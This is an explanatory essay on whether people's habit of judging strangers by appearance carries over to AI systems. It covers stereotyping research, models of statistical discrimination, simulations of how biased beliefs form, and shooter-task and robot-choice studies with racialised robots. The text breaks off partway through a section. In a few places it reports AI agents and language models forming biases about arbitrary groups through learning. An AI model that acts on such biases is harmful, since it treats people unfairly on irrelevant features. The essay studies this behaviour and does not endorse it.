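# Whether people's habit of judging by appearance carries over to AI systems

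## The argument, and how people use appearance to judge strangers

People form expectations of strangers from what they can see and hear: skin colour, sex, age, clothes, an accent. Psychologists study this habit as social categorisation (sorting people into groups) and stereotyping. *Social categorization* (Freeman, 2024) cites classic work from the 1950s and 1960s in which Gordon Allport, Muzafer Sherif and Henri Tajfel argued that judging people by category saves mental effort. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now replace one or both people in many encounters where people used to judge each other this way. How much of the habit carries over is an open question.

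A *visible feature* is anything an observer can perceive before an interaction, such as skin colour, sex, dress, voice or a group label. A *prior* is what an observer expects of someone before seeing evidence about that individual. *Individual evidence* is information about a particular person or system, such as its record, rather than about its group. A *stereotype* is a belief that members of a group share a trait, whether or not the belief is accurate. *Bayesian reasoning in the social domain* (Cao, 2019) claims that when people reason about other people, their priors are stereotypes. The two are not quite the same, because a stereotype concerns a group while a prior concerns one member of it, and a friend's warning can supply a prior without any stereotype. With a complete stranger, though, the group is often the only information the observer has.

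### The argument in four steps

1. A person who meets a stranger cannot observe the stranger's intentions or ability.
2. People therefore use visible features as a stand-in for both.
3. AI systems face the same lack of information about the people and systems they deal with, and people face it about AI systems.
4. So visible features will do the same job in these new encounters, and AI systems may use them more efficiently than people do.

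The nearest published version of the argument comes from robotics. Wagner (2010), in *Using Stereotypes to Understand One's Interactive Partner*, notes that people use categories to "simplify and speed" their perception of others, and presents an algorithm that lets a robot build generalised models of the people it interacts with. A longer paper, Wagner (2013), develops the idea for robots that are to work as teammates or assistants. But Wagner is proposing a design, on the grounds that categories would help robots as they help people, and covers only robots judging people. The four-step argument is a much broader prediction that the habit will turn up in AI systems whether or not anybody builds it in.

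The argument has logical gaps. Missing information gives an observer a reason to look for a stand-in, but it does not determine which stand-in the observer picks or how much weight it gets. Unlike a person looking at a stranger at a bus stop, a software agent may be able to look up another agent's record before dealing with it, in which case step 3 fails for that pair. Step 2 also depends on what the observer has learned. According to *Who Differentiates by Skin Color?*, a study of status judgements in Chile, people fall back on whatever information their culture and experience have marked as relevant. A diploma labels its holder explicitly, but skin colour suggests status only to an observer who has learned the association. So the argument applies to AI systems only if they have learned some associations too, from human data or their own experience.

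The prediction covers three cases, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. When people judge AI systems, the observers have ordinary human habits and only the target is new. When AI systems judge people, from a photograph or a voice for example, only the observer is new. When AI agents judge one another, both are new. Many of these agents are LLM agents, which are large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) set up to act and make decisions over several steps.

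"The same habit" is ambiguous as well. *Carry-over of content* happens when human stereotypes about particular groups enter encounters with AI. For example, someone may expect less of a robot because its casing is dark, or a language model may repeat an association it learned from human writing. *Carry-over of process* happens when AI systems form group expectations the way people do, possibly about groups no human has heard of, such as agents with a blue tag. Either can happen without the other. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) offers an example of carry-over of process. Its simulated agents learned by trial and error whom to choose as a partner, and they came to rely on easily perceived traits instead of the attributes that mattered for the task.

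The argument depends on its first two steps being true of people. The evidence for them is extensive, though less uniform than the argument implies.

### Warmth and competence

Intentions and ability, the two unknowns in step 1, match the two dimensions that dominate research on social judgement. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call them warmth and competence. Warmth covers traits related to perceived intent, such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence covers those related to perceived ability, such as intelligence, skill and efficacy. They cite work from Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory in which the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. People judge warmth first and give it more weight. Fiske and colleagues suggest that this evolved because whether a stranger means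 harm matters more to survival than whether the stranger can carry it out.

People rate whole groups on the same two scales, warmth and competence, and the ratings fall into four combinations. American respondents rated middle-class people high on both and homeless people low on both. They rated older and disabled people as warm but incompetent, and rich people as competent but cold. The mixed combinations show that a stereotype need not be purely hostile. People pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, and both help and exclude them. They envy groups they see as competent but cold, and may shop at those groups' stores in good times but loot them when order breaks down.

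By the time of the review, researchers had tested the scheme in 19 nations, and it fitted nearly everywhere. The exception was in Asian countries, where respondents rated their own society's mainstream groups neutrally instead of high on both dimensions. Researchers who study faces often label their two dimensions trustworthiness and dominance, so the second dimension is less settled than the word "universal" suggests. The argument requires only that people want to know roughly the two things that are hidden from them in step 1.

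### Sorting by sex, race and age

People can apply a group stereotype to a stranger only after placing the stranger in that group. To find out whether people place strangers in groups unprompted, psychologists use a memory test called "Who Said What", which Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978) developed in *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*. In their first experiment, 21 white students at Harvard's summer school watched a fifteen-minute slide show with a soundtrack, in which three black and three white men discussed how to advertise a play. Each man made six suggestions, and the students then had to match all 36 to photographs of the speakers.

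They did little better than guessing, with about 25 errors on average where pure guessing would produce 30. The test is designed to show which speakers people confuse. A student who remembers only that a black man said something will credit it to the wrong black man more often than to a white man. Students made an average of 12.36 errors within a race and 8.67 between races, after a correction for each speaker having two colleagues of his own race and three of the other. *Bases contextuales y categoriales de la memoria de personas y de estereotipia* (1989), the paper's Spanish translation, gives the same figures. The experimenters had warned half of the students about the memory test, but this made no difference to the pattern. Only one student admitted to using race as a memory aid, and justified it at length. A second experiment, with 46 students and a discussion among three men and three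 women, produced the same result for sex.

The white students mixed up white speakers with each other about as readily as they mixed up black speakers, which does not fit the explanation that unfamiliar faces look alike.

Taylor and colleagues did not test age, but later researchers did. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, summarize the research since then as showing that people spontaneously sort newcomers by sex, age and race, usually with large effects. Their own version of the experiment used eight speakers and 24 statements. On a scale where 0 means no sorting and 1 is the maximum, they measured .78 for sex, .74 for race when all the speakers were men, and .50 for race when all were women.

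Of these, sorting by race is the easiest to change. Pietraszewski and colleagues think the mind tracks race because race has served as a clue to who sides with whom, and that a better clue should replace it. Robert Kurzban, with Tooby and Cosmides, had tested this earlier using an argument between two racially mixed basketball teams. When every player wore the same grey shirt, sorting by race was .67. When each team had its own shirt colour, it fell to .49, and with a different set of photographs it fell from .57 to .15. Shirt colour alone does not explain the drop, because sorting by race hardly changed when Pietraszewski and colleagues dressed unconnected speakers in bright red and yellow.

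The size of the drop is in doubt. *Can race really be erased?* (Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel, 2014) repeated the basketball experiment online with 463 participants and a preregistered plan. Team shirts reduced sorting by race but did not erase it. The effect was .09, compared with .18 and .28 in the original pair of comparisons, while sorting by team rose steeply.

In *Who Do We Remember?*, Chaudhuri, Bobrow and Chatterjee (2026) found much less sorting by race to begin with. They tested 497 American adults on eight faces that varied in sex, race and the presence of a facial scar. Their score, the share of errors within a category minus the share between categories, was 0.29 for sex and −0.04 for race. They did not correct for chance. Random guessing would give about −0.14 for race, because three of the seven wrong faces share the speaker's race and four do not, so people were still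 sorting by race, but only weakly. Each combination of features had only one face, so some of this could be due to the particular faces.

*Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions* points out that the standard comparison of errors picks up a variety of processes, not just the sorting it is meant to measure. People sort others by sex consistently across these experiments, but how much they sort by race depends a good deal on the context. This matters for AI because if people sort by team shirt instead of race as soon as the shirt predicts who sides with whom, the underlying process is not tied to the old human categories, and a new group label might trigger it just as well.

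### Faces and clothes

People's expectations of a stranger depend only partly on the group they sort the stranger into. They also quickly infer traits from the face. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First Impressions*, ran five experiments, one each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Some participants saw an unfamiliar face for only 100 milliseconds. Their judgements correlated highly with those other people made with no time limit, and longer viewing did not significantly improve the match. These impressions are quick and consistent, but that does not make them accurate, because many people can share the same mistaken idea of what an honest face looks like.

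Clothes have a similar effect. In Chicago Booth Review's *A Q&A with Alexander Todorov* (2021), Todorov says that people form impressions from whatever is available and keep using a cue after being told not to. He was describing the results of nine experiments, in which participants saw photographs of faces above clothes that other raters had judged to look slightly "richer" or "poorer", and rated each person's competence from 1 to 9. The difference in dress was subtle enough that people who described the clothes in their own words did not call them notably rich or poor. In the first experiment, with 24 students, the same face scored 1.84 points higher with richer clothes.

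The experimenters then tried to remove the effect. They told participants that everyone in the photographs worked in sales and earned around $80,000 a year, and the gap stayed at 1.78 points. When they asked another group to ignore the clothes, the gap was 0.95, about half the original figure. The request may have helped somewhat, although the two groups were made up of different people. Swapping suits and ties for casual tops left a gap of 0.76. A $100 prize for the most accurate rater had no visible effect. In the last experiment, participants chose between two faces that earlier raters had judged equally competent. They picked the one in richer clothes 69% of the time, whether or not the experimenters had warned them that clothing was uninformative. All the faces were men's because, according to Princeton's school of public affairs, people judge men's and women's competence in systematically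 different ways, and the researchers wanted to keep those differences out of the study (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

Clothing can change which racial group an observer puts someone in. Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, generated 16 faces by computer, morphed each from white to black in 13 steps, and dressed them in either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. Thirty-four students pressed a key for "White" or "Black". For a face in the middle of the range, the janitor's uniform raised the odds of the answer "Black" by about 20%. In a second experiment, 21 students answered with a computer mouse, and the odds rose by about 30%. When these students called a face in a janitor's uniform white, their hand drifted towards "Black" on the way to "White". Both effects grew as the face became more ambiguous.

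Freeman and colleagues explain this with a small neural network that reproduces the pattern. The uniform activates the category "janitor", which activates "low status". Because "low status" is linked to "Black", it adds support for that answer while the network is still categorizing the face. This extra support can change the answer when the face is ambiguous, but not when it is clear. The samples were small and the shifts modest, and Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes about pay or intelligence, rather than status, could explain the effect. Still, the result complicates step 2, in which the observer first sees a feature and then draws a conclusion from it, because here the stereotype already affects what the observer sees.

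### Two reasons to treat people differently

Suppose an employer turns down applicants from some group. She may dislike the group and prefer not to have its members around, even at a cost to her business. This is *taste-based discrimination*, which means treating individuals differently because of a liking or dislike for their group. Or she may have no feelings about the group, but believe that membership predicts poor work, which she can't observe in advance. This is *statistical discrimination*, which means treating individuals differently because a visible feature is believed to predict something that matters. Both employers reject the applicant, but they should respond differently to evidence about the individual. An excellent record should change the employer's mind if she was only guessing at skill, but not if she dislikes the group.

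The four-step argument is about statistical discrimination. Because it starts from missing information rather than dislike, it can extend to machines that may have no likes or dislikes. But the clothing experiments fit the statistical account badly. If participants had been using clothes to guess at income, and income to guess at competence, then learning that everyone earned the same should have shrunk the gap in perceived competence, but it barely did. The experiments also show little sign of dislike. People seem to keep making the inference out of habit when it is no longer justified. Whether an AI system does the same is a separate question to test from whether it uses visible features at all.

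People without prejudice can also misjudge others. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) attributes statistical discrimination to "fully rational and non-prejudiced agents". In its model, firms take turns hiring. Each hires once, considers only its own immediate gain, and estimates candidates' skills from the shared record of past hires. Even when two groups of workers start out identical, the firms can keep underestimating one of them indefinitely, which leaves everyone worse off.

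## When a visible feature is good evidence and when it misleads

An employer who rejects applicants because she thinks their group lacks skill is making a prediction, which may be well or badly founded. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much weight such a prediction should give to group membership. Edmund Phelps published the standard model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain restated and criticised it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). The mathematics applies to any observer who knows a stranger's group and has some imperfect evidence about the individual.

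### Weighing the group against the individual

The employer wants to know an applicant's skill, q, but she sees only a test score, y. The score is the skill plus an error, u, so y = q + u. Errors average zero and are unrelated to skill. Within each group, skill and errors both follow bell curves, and average skill is α.

If the employer plotted skill against score for everyone in the group, her best guess for a given score would lie on the straight line that fits the points most closely. The slope of that line is the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the score. Since errors have no connection with skill, the covariance is just the variance of skill. The variance of the score is the variance of skill plus the variance of the errors. So the slope is

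γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The line passes through the point where skill and score both equal the group average, which makes the best guess α + γ(y − α). Rearranged, this is

estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual signal.

Test theorists call γ the reliability of the score. The employer can only guess the group average when γ is 0, because the test is worthless, but can ignore the group when γ is 1, because the test is perfect.

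Suppose two groups average 50 and 60, and one applicant from each scores 70 on a test with γ = 0.5. The estimates are 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for the applicant from the lower-scoring group and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 for the other. Both estimates are below 70 because a high score is partly luck. The ten-point difference between the group averages produces a five-point difference between two people with the same score. This gap equals (1 − γ) times the difference between the averages, so it narrows as the individual evidence improves.

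If the averages are correct, no other guess is more accurate, but equally able people still get unequal treatment. Applicants whose true skill is 70 will score 70 on average, so the estimates of their skill will average 60 in one group and 65 in the other. Aigner and Cain consider errors about individuals inevitable. They define discrimination against a group as a mismatch between its average pay and its average productivity, which doesn't arise here because the overestimates and underestimates within each group cancel out.

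The errors stop cancelling out if the employer is wrong about a group's average. Suppose both groups average 60, but she believes one averages 50. The right estimate for both applicants is 65, but she estimates 60 for the one from that group. Her estimate for every other member of the group will also be five points too low, whatever they score.

The example also roughly shows how much the group label helps. Suppose skill and error each have a standard deviation of 10, so γ is 0.5, and the groups are the same size. If the groups average 50 and 60, an employer who uses those averages has a mean squared error of 50, while one who ignores the groups and uses the overall average of 55 has an error of about 56. Now suppose both groups average 55, but the employer believes they average 50 and 60. Her error is again about 56, when using the correct average would have made it 50. Using a ten-point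 difference therefore lowers the error by about 6 if the difference is real and raises it by about 6 if it isn't, so an observer who can't say which is more likely gains nothing by using it.

Two groups with the same average can still be treated differently if the test is noisier for one of them. Suppose both average 60, with γ = 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. A score of 80 then gives estimates of 70 and 65, and a score of 40 gives 50 and 55. Scores change the estimate less for the group with the noisier test, which hurts its members who do well and helps those who do badly. Phelps had mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for black workers than for white ones. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students. The two groups still earn the same on average in this version, unless employers dislike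 risk. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) explains that risk-averse employers pay less for workers whose ability is harder to judge.

People don't follow the formula very closely even when told the correct averages. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) reports an experiment in which 241 Americans estimated the "values" of fictitious people, who belonged to an orange group averaging 60 or a green group averaging 40. In the main version of the task, participants learned a person's colour and then had a quarter of a second to look at a grid containing as many black dots as the person's value. They learned the right answer after each of 75 guesses. Even in the second half of the session, they guessed 1.8 points too high for orange people and 1.7 too low for green ones.

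These participants also gave the group averages too little weight, 0.16 to 0.20, when the blurriness of what they saw justified about 0.44. An ideal statistician would have treated the two groups more differently than they did, but would not have misread the dots. The misreading disappeared among participants who judged only one colour and, with practice, mostly disappeared among those who saw the dots before learning the colour. Esponda and colleagues conclude that knowing the group changes how people perceive the individual evidence. This violates the formula's assumption that the signal stays the same whatever the observer believes about the group.

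### How a false average survives

Aigner and Cain doubted that employers could stay wrong about group averages for long. A firm that overrated white workers would overpay them and lose out to competitors who judged better. They thought mistakes explained discrimination even less well than dislike did, because an employer who indulges a dislike at least gets some satisfaction for the money. In a footnote, they conceded that the argument fails if all current and potential employers make the same mistake.

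Their view seems to have lasted. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 7% of empirical economics papers on discrimination consider that the beliefs behind it may be inaccurate. It also shows that ignoring this possibility leads researchers to misidentify the source of the discrimination they find.

The argument from competition also depends on somebody collecting the evidence that would expose the mistake. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) shows why a sensible observer might not collect it. For example, a newcomer to a city needs favours from strangers, who belong to four groups. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but she doesn't know this. She asks one person per round for 40 rounds and wants as much help as possible. She has to balance repeating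 what has worked against *exploration*, which means trying options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a standard way to strike this balance. The simulated newcomer counts each group's successes and failures, with both counts starting at one. She estimates a group's rate of helping by dividing its successes by the total, so every group starts at 0.5. The counts also define a probability distribution for the group's true rate, which is wide while the counts are small. In each round she draws one random value from each group's distribution and approaches the group with the highest draw. She still sometimes approaches groups she knows little about, because a wide distribution can produce a high value.

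Say the red group has the highest draw in the first round, and the red stranger helps. The red counts become two and one, and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A second success raises it to 0.75, while a failure would have returned it to 0.5. The other three groups are untried and still at 0.5. Red is now more likely to produce the highest draw, and because nine out of ten red strangers help, its lead tends to grow.

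The newcomer keeps underestimating the groups she neglects because her estimate for each group starts at 0.5 and only experience can raise it to 0.9. Eight successes in a row would be enough, but if she approaches a group only twice, her estimate can't get above 0.75. An early refusal has a lasting effect because it makes her less likely to go back and find out that it was unusual. In 50 simulated runs, the typical newcomer settled on one group and rated it above the others, and chance in the early rounds determined which group it was. When the program chose groups at random instead, newcomers had equal contact with every group and their estimates were more accurate.

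When the groups really differed, with helping rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90%, Thompson sampling led the simulated newcomer to find the best group and estimate most of the rates accurately. The false stereotypes arose when all groups were equally good, so she lost nothing by sticking with her favourite, though the groups she overlooked were harmed. The result also depends on her starting out too pessimistic. If she had initially expected 90% of strangers to help, her estimates would have stayed about right even for the groups she neglected.

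Bai and colleagues then ran the task as an online game with 2,404 adults in two experiments. Players visited the fictional Toma City, met members of four groups called Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, and earned a cent whenever the person they picked helped with their business. The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the two most relevant conditions, all groups helped 90% of the time and players knew nothing about them in advance. Players who chose their own partners gave their favourite group about 22 of their 40 turns and their least favourite about five. Afterwards, they estimated how often each group would help in 100 tries, and their estimates averaged 86, 67, 57 and 42, from the best-rated group to the worst. Players who were assigned ten partners from each group gave average estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76.

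Some of that spread probably comes from ranking each player's groups before averaging, since random errors will always put one group on top. The extra spread among players who chose is therefore more informative. Their gap between best and worst was 44 points, compared with 17 among the others. In the second experiment, with 2,005 participants, the gaps were 32 and 22, so the effect held up but was much smaller, at 10 points rather than 27.

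The larger experiment also tested whether the act of choosing caused the effect. Some participants only watched the sequence of partners and rewards that another player had produced. They ended up with a gap of 35 points, slightly larger than the gap among people who had chosen. A lopsided sample seems to be enough to produce the effect, whoever selected it. A false average could spread this way from one observer to another, but the experiments explain only individual stereotypes, because different players should end up with different favourites, whereas the stereotypes that matter most in a society are shared.

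*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, extends the account to warmth and competence, the two dimensions on which people usually judge groups. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that language models also developed biases about invented groups in a version of the process that involved assigning tasks.

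Missing evidence plays a similar role in *The emergence of discrimination due to miscategorization* (Yasar, 2024), which simulates agents deciding whether to fight or back down when they meet an opponent. Each opponent has one visible trait that affects who wins and another that doesn't. Some agents keep separate records for every combination of traits, some track only the trait that matters, and some lump all opponents together. They all start out fully confident of winning and update their beliefs only after a fight, so neither side learns anything when one backs down.

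Agents became consistently aggressive towards those with the irrelevant trait, even though the two groups started out identical. Tracking every trait was an advantage when fights did little harm, but when fights did a lot of harm, the agents that ignored all the traits did better because they fought less. So whether noticing a visible feature helps can depend on how much harm a mistake does, as well as on whether the feature predicts anything.

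### Expectations that make themselves true

A false belief can also become true because people act on it. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models two groups of workers who start out identical. Each worker decides whether to pay for training. Employers then see the worker's group and a noisy test result, and decide whom to put in the better job.

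An employer who thinks that few members of a group have trained will demand a better result from them. Suppose she gains as much from promoting a trained worker as she loses from promoting an untrained one. If she believes that half the group has trained, she will promote anyone whose result is at least as likely to come from a trained worker as from an untrained one. If she believes that only a fifth has trained, the result must be at least four times as likely to come from a trained worker. With a standard that high, training may lead to promotion too rarely to be worthwhile. Fewer members of the group then train, which makes the employer's belief true.

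An audit would find no error in her beliefs, since the group really is less skilled by the time she meets its members. The visible feature has become good evidence, but only because employers treated it as evidence. Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure, because employers and the disadvantaged group would both be better off if employers raised their expectations and the group trained more at the same time. Better data on current performance would not reveal the failure, because the data would confirm the stereotype.

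### Markers that people can change

All of these models assume that group membership is fixed and easy to see. *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, by Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, relaxes that assumption and tests what happens when the categories become unreliable. Cailin O'Connor, one of its co-authors, has argued that this kind of inequality requires visible categories, people who adjust their behaviour to them, and learning.

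Pairs of agents divide ten units, with each agent demanding four, five or six. If the demands total ten or less, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise, each gets a fallback payment. Populations without markers usually learn to split evenly. When half the agents carry a red tag and half a blue one, the population can instead settle on a rule that blues demand six from reds and reds demand four from blues. The colours never indicate ability, and at first they mean nothing. Once the rule has taken hold, though, they are excellent evidence of what a partner will demand, and a red agent who demands five from a blue one gets only the fallback.

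In the first simulation, agents had a 2% chance per round of copying another agent's tag. Even splits became much more common, including when blues had the better fallback and would normally have gotten the larger share. Reds who were getting the smaller share copied blue tags, which removed the difference the rule depended on. When only blues could change their tags, they stayed distinct from reds and the unequal split usually survived.

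Another simulation fixed each agent's group but made its tag unreliable. If bargaining failed, blues received three and reds received nothing. With perfectly reliable tags, blues ended up with the larger share in 72% of runs. That fell to 56% when reds showed the wrong tag a quarter of the time, and to 10% when blues did. A blue who demands six but looks red meets other agents who also demand six, so they reach no deal and the aggressive strategy stops working. The third simulation replaced the two tags with a sliding scale, more like skin colour or age, and inequality appeared mostly where the groups remained visibly distinct.

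The simulations model how groups divide a resource, and Popa-Wyatt and colleagues have human groups in mind. They point out that societies have passed laws to stop people from changing their markers, such as the sumptuary laws that regulated dress. But the basic result is general enough to apply to machines. A marker supports a rule only while observers can use it to tell who belongs to which group, and those who lose by the rule have a reason to make the marker less reliable.

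### What a machine's appearance is worth

Skin colour is hard to change, clothes are easy to change, and accents fall in between. Most of what an observer sees or hears of a machine is as easy to change as clothes. A designer picks the colour of a robot's casing, a developer picks an assistant's voice from a list, and the same model can be used with any of them. If those choices are unrelated to the model inside, robots with dark casings are on average as able as robots with pale ones, and the formula gives both the same estimate. An observer who expects 50 from one and 60 from the other has made the employer's mistake about two groups that are actually equal.

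Among people, a visible feature can predict skill for historical reasons, for example because schools excluded one group. Robots have no such history of exclusion based on their colour. People may still apply human stereotypes to machines, but any accuracy those stereotypes had among people does not carry over.

Appearance becomes informative if designers match it to a system's role. If a company gave its medical assistant a calm, elderly voice and its game characters squeaky ones, customers could correctly infer from the voice what a system is for, but not how well it works. Even that inference might not hold for another company's products. Buyers' prejudice could also become self-fulfilling, as in the loop that Coate and Loury describe. If buyers trusted medical advice only from deep voices, a developer would have little reason to spend money on medical skill for an assistant with a high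 voice, so high-voiced assistants would end up giving worse medical advice, as buyers had assumed.

Some physical features are good evidence of what a system can do because the task requires them. A robot without arms, for example, can't lift a patient. A face on a screen or a tone of voice rarely limits ability in this way.

Individual evidence about machines may also be hard to interpret. A confident, fluent answer from a person is often a sign of knowledge, but it may mean less from a machine that answers everything fluently. If so, the observer's signal is noisier and γ is lower, so she should rely more on her prior. That is a mistake, however, if her prior is based on the machine's casing rather than on something relevant.

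The groups that matter for judging an AI system are mostly invisible. Knowing the developer helps, because systems from the same developer often share training methods and data, but knowing the exact version helps more. Individual evidence deserves weight with people because members of a human group differ widely in ability, whereas copies of one model version hardly differ at all. For these copies, Var(q) in the formula is close to zero, so γ is too, and the best estimate of any copy is the average for its version. Relying almost entirely on the group is therefore close to correct here, though it is usually a mistake with people. For the same reason, one copy's track record is evidence about all the others, at least while they run with the same instructions and tools and the developer hasn't quietly updated the model.

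A version name is still only a label in a text field, which is even easier to copy than a casing. If agents with a respected name get better treatment, other agents' operators have a reason to claim it, just as the red agents adopted blue tags. The name remains good evidence only if the observer can check it.

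## How people treat machines that are given a racial appearance

Applying stereotypes about human skin to a robot because of its colour is an example of carry-over of content. Researchers have looked for this with *racialised robots*, which are robots whose colour or features lead people to assign them a race. Studies usually show people machines that differ only in colour and test whether any differences in how people treat them match stereotypes about humans.

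### The shooter task

The best-known experiments use a video game that Correll and colleagues introduced in 2002, in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*. The game shows pictures of black and white men, each holding a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or a soda can. The player has a split second to shoot the armed men and spare the others. American players, both black and white, shot armed black men faster than armed white men, and held fire faster when an unarmed man was white. Psychologists call this pattern shooter bias, and a later meta-analysis of 42 studies supports it. Bias here means that race affects the two decisions differently, so a player who reacts more slowly to every dark picture doesn't count as biased.

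In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues added robots to the shooter bias game. They recoloured pictures of the Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match black or white human skin, and mixed them with the original pictures of men. Players showed shooter bias towards the dark robots as well as towards black men. They also largely agreed on which race each robot was, even though they could answer "does not apply", according to Scoop's *Robots and racism research*.

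These players may have had race on their minds already, because they had rated black and white Americans before the game started. In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) called this a classic example of priming, in which activating an idea influences a later task. In their own pilot study, they asked no questions about stereotypes before showing 198 people videos of a black or a white Darwin-Mini, a humanoid robot about 27 centimetres tall, making happy or angry gestures. Viewers recognised 64% of the black robot's angry gestures and 59% of the white robot's. They rated the intensity of the black robot's anger at 4.17 out of 5 and the white robot's at 4.01, a difference that could easily be chance. The results for happiness were almost identical.

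The pilot doesn't settle much, because recognising a gesture is very different from deciding whether to shoot. Ogunyale and colleagues also had no primed group for comparison, so they could not show that priming had caused the earlier result.

Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, tested more directly whether questions about race had primed players to show the bias. They removed the pictures of people and left all questions about race until after the game. Each of 106 American participants responded to 128 pictures of dark or pale Nao robots over two rounds. The bias remained, so it does not depend on such priming, but it was tiny. In the first round, players took 638 milliseconds to spare an unarmed dark robot and 633 to spare an unarmed pale one. In the second, they took 627 and 619. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast, so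 only half of the pattern found with human targets appeared, and colour had no significant effect on their accuracy.

After the game, 86% of players assigned the robots a race, though they could have declined. Of the options, 65% chose white for the pale robot, while 47% chose black and 21% chose Latino for the dark one. People are clearly willing to assign a robot a race when asked, but it is less clear that race explains the few milliseconds of hesitation, because the game had no dark robot in a colour that human skin never has. Addison and colleagues suggest trying such colours. A navy blue Nao, for example, would help to separate a reaction to race from a reaction to dark surfaces.

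### Adding a brown robot

In a second experiment, Addison and colleagues added a robot with light brown skin and two more models, the InMoov and the Robosapien. Each of the 312 participants saw only one model. This time there was no significant shooter bias overall (p = .073) or among participants who saw the Nao (p = .70).

Addison and colleagues suspect that the brown robot reduced the bias, and suggest that more varied robots might reduce racial bias towards robots generally. A third colour may do this by making the categories less clear. Only 28% of participants now called the dark Nao black, down from 47%, while 22% called it Latino. Extra categories don't seem to have this effect with human targets. A 2012 study found that players stayed biased against black men when Latino and Asian men were also in the game, so if the robot result holds up, perceived race is easier to disrupt in robots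 than in people.

I would not put much weight on it, however.

 

Each player responded to only ten pictures of each combination of colour and object, compared with 32 in the first experiment, which makes an effect of a few milliseconds much harder to detect. No group played the two-colour version at the same time, so the paper is comparing separate experiments. The bias also did not vanish for every robot. Players who saw the Robosapien took 595 milliseconds to spare the dark version, against 583 for the brown and 586 for the pale. Addison and colleagues report this in a footnote but conclude that the bias disappeared whichever robot people saw.

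### Choosing a robot for a job

Split-second reactions are a poor guide to how people treat a robot when they have time to think. In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026), 421 American adults had time to think before choosing a robot. About a quarter each were Asian, black, Latino and white. They saw four workplaces with no people in them: a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field. For each workplace, they chose one of six robots that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones taken from photographs of faces, one was silver and one was teal. The robots came in five body designs, from a machine without limbs to a full human outline, and each participant saw only one design.

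The percentage of participants who chose each colour was as follows.

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Sports | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

Teal and silver were the most popular robot colours overall, together making up about half of all choices. The hospital was the only workplace where a skin tone was the most popular choice. Among the skin tones, people preferred light robots for the hospital and tutoring, and dark robots for construction and sports.

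He and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. Among the 835 choices of a skin-toned robot, which leave out silver and teal, the odds ratio for choosing the light robot was 4.43 in the hospital and 4.99 in tutoring, both compared with construction. These ratios are larger than the increases in the light robot's share of choices. Its share rose from about 19% for construction to 51% for the hospital, less than a threefold increase, while its odds rose from about 0.23 to 1.04.

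The effect of the workplace is still substantial, but it matches human stereotypes only roughly. He and colleagues cite research that links Latinos with manual labour, Asians with academic ability, black people with athletics and white people with professional work. Participants chose the dark robot more often than the brown one for construction, where these stereotypes would favour the brown robot. For tutoring, they chose the light robot more than twice as often as the medium one, which the stereotypes would favour. The choices in the table follow a simpler division, with light colours for care and teaching and dark colours for physical work.

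Participants did not simply favour robots of their own colour. White participants were the group least likely to choose the light robot for the hospital, at 17%, compared with 38% of Asian participants. For construction, 32% of black and 27% of white participants chose the dark robot, but fewer than 10% of Asian and Latino participants did.

If people were treating colour as race, the pattern should be stronger for robots that look more human, since a box without limbs gives little reason to think of skin. He and colleagues predicted this, but human-likeness had no significant effect in their regressions. They still argue that bias peaks at a moderate level of human-likeness, because the light robot's share in the hospital reached about 42% for the middle design. The regressions tested for a steady rise or fall across the five designs, so they could easily have missed such a peak. They also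 did not test whether the effect of the workplace changed with the design, so the prediction remains largely untested.

### Does seeing a worker change the choice?

In a second experiment, He and colleagues put a human worker in each picture and measured how often 617 new participants chose the robot whose skin tone matched the worker's. Each participant saw two workers who fitted the stereotype for the job, such as a Latino construction worker or a white hospital professional, and two who did not, such as a white construction worker.

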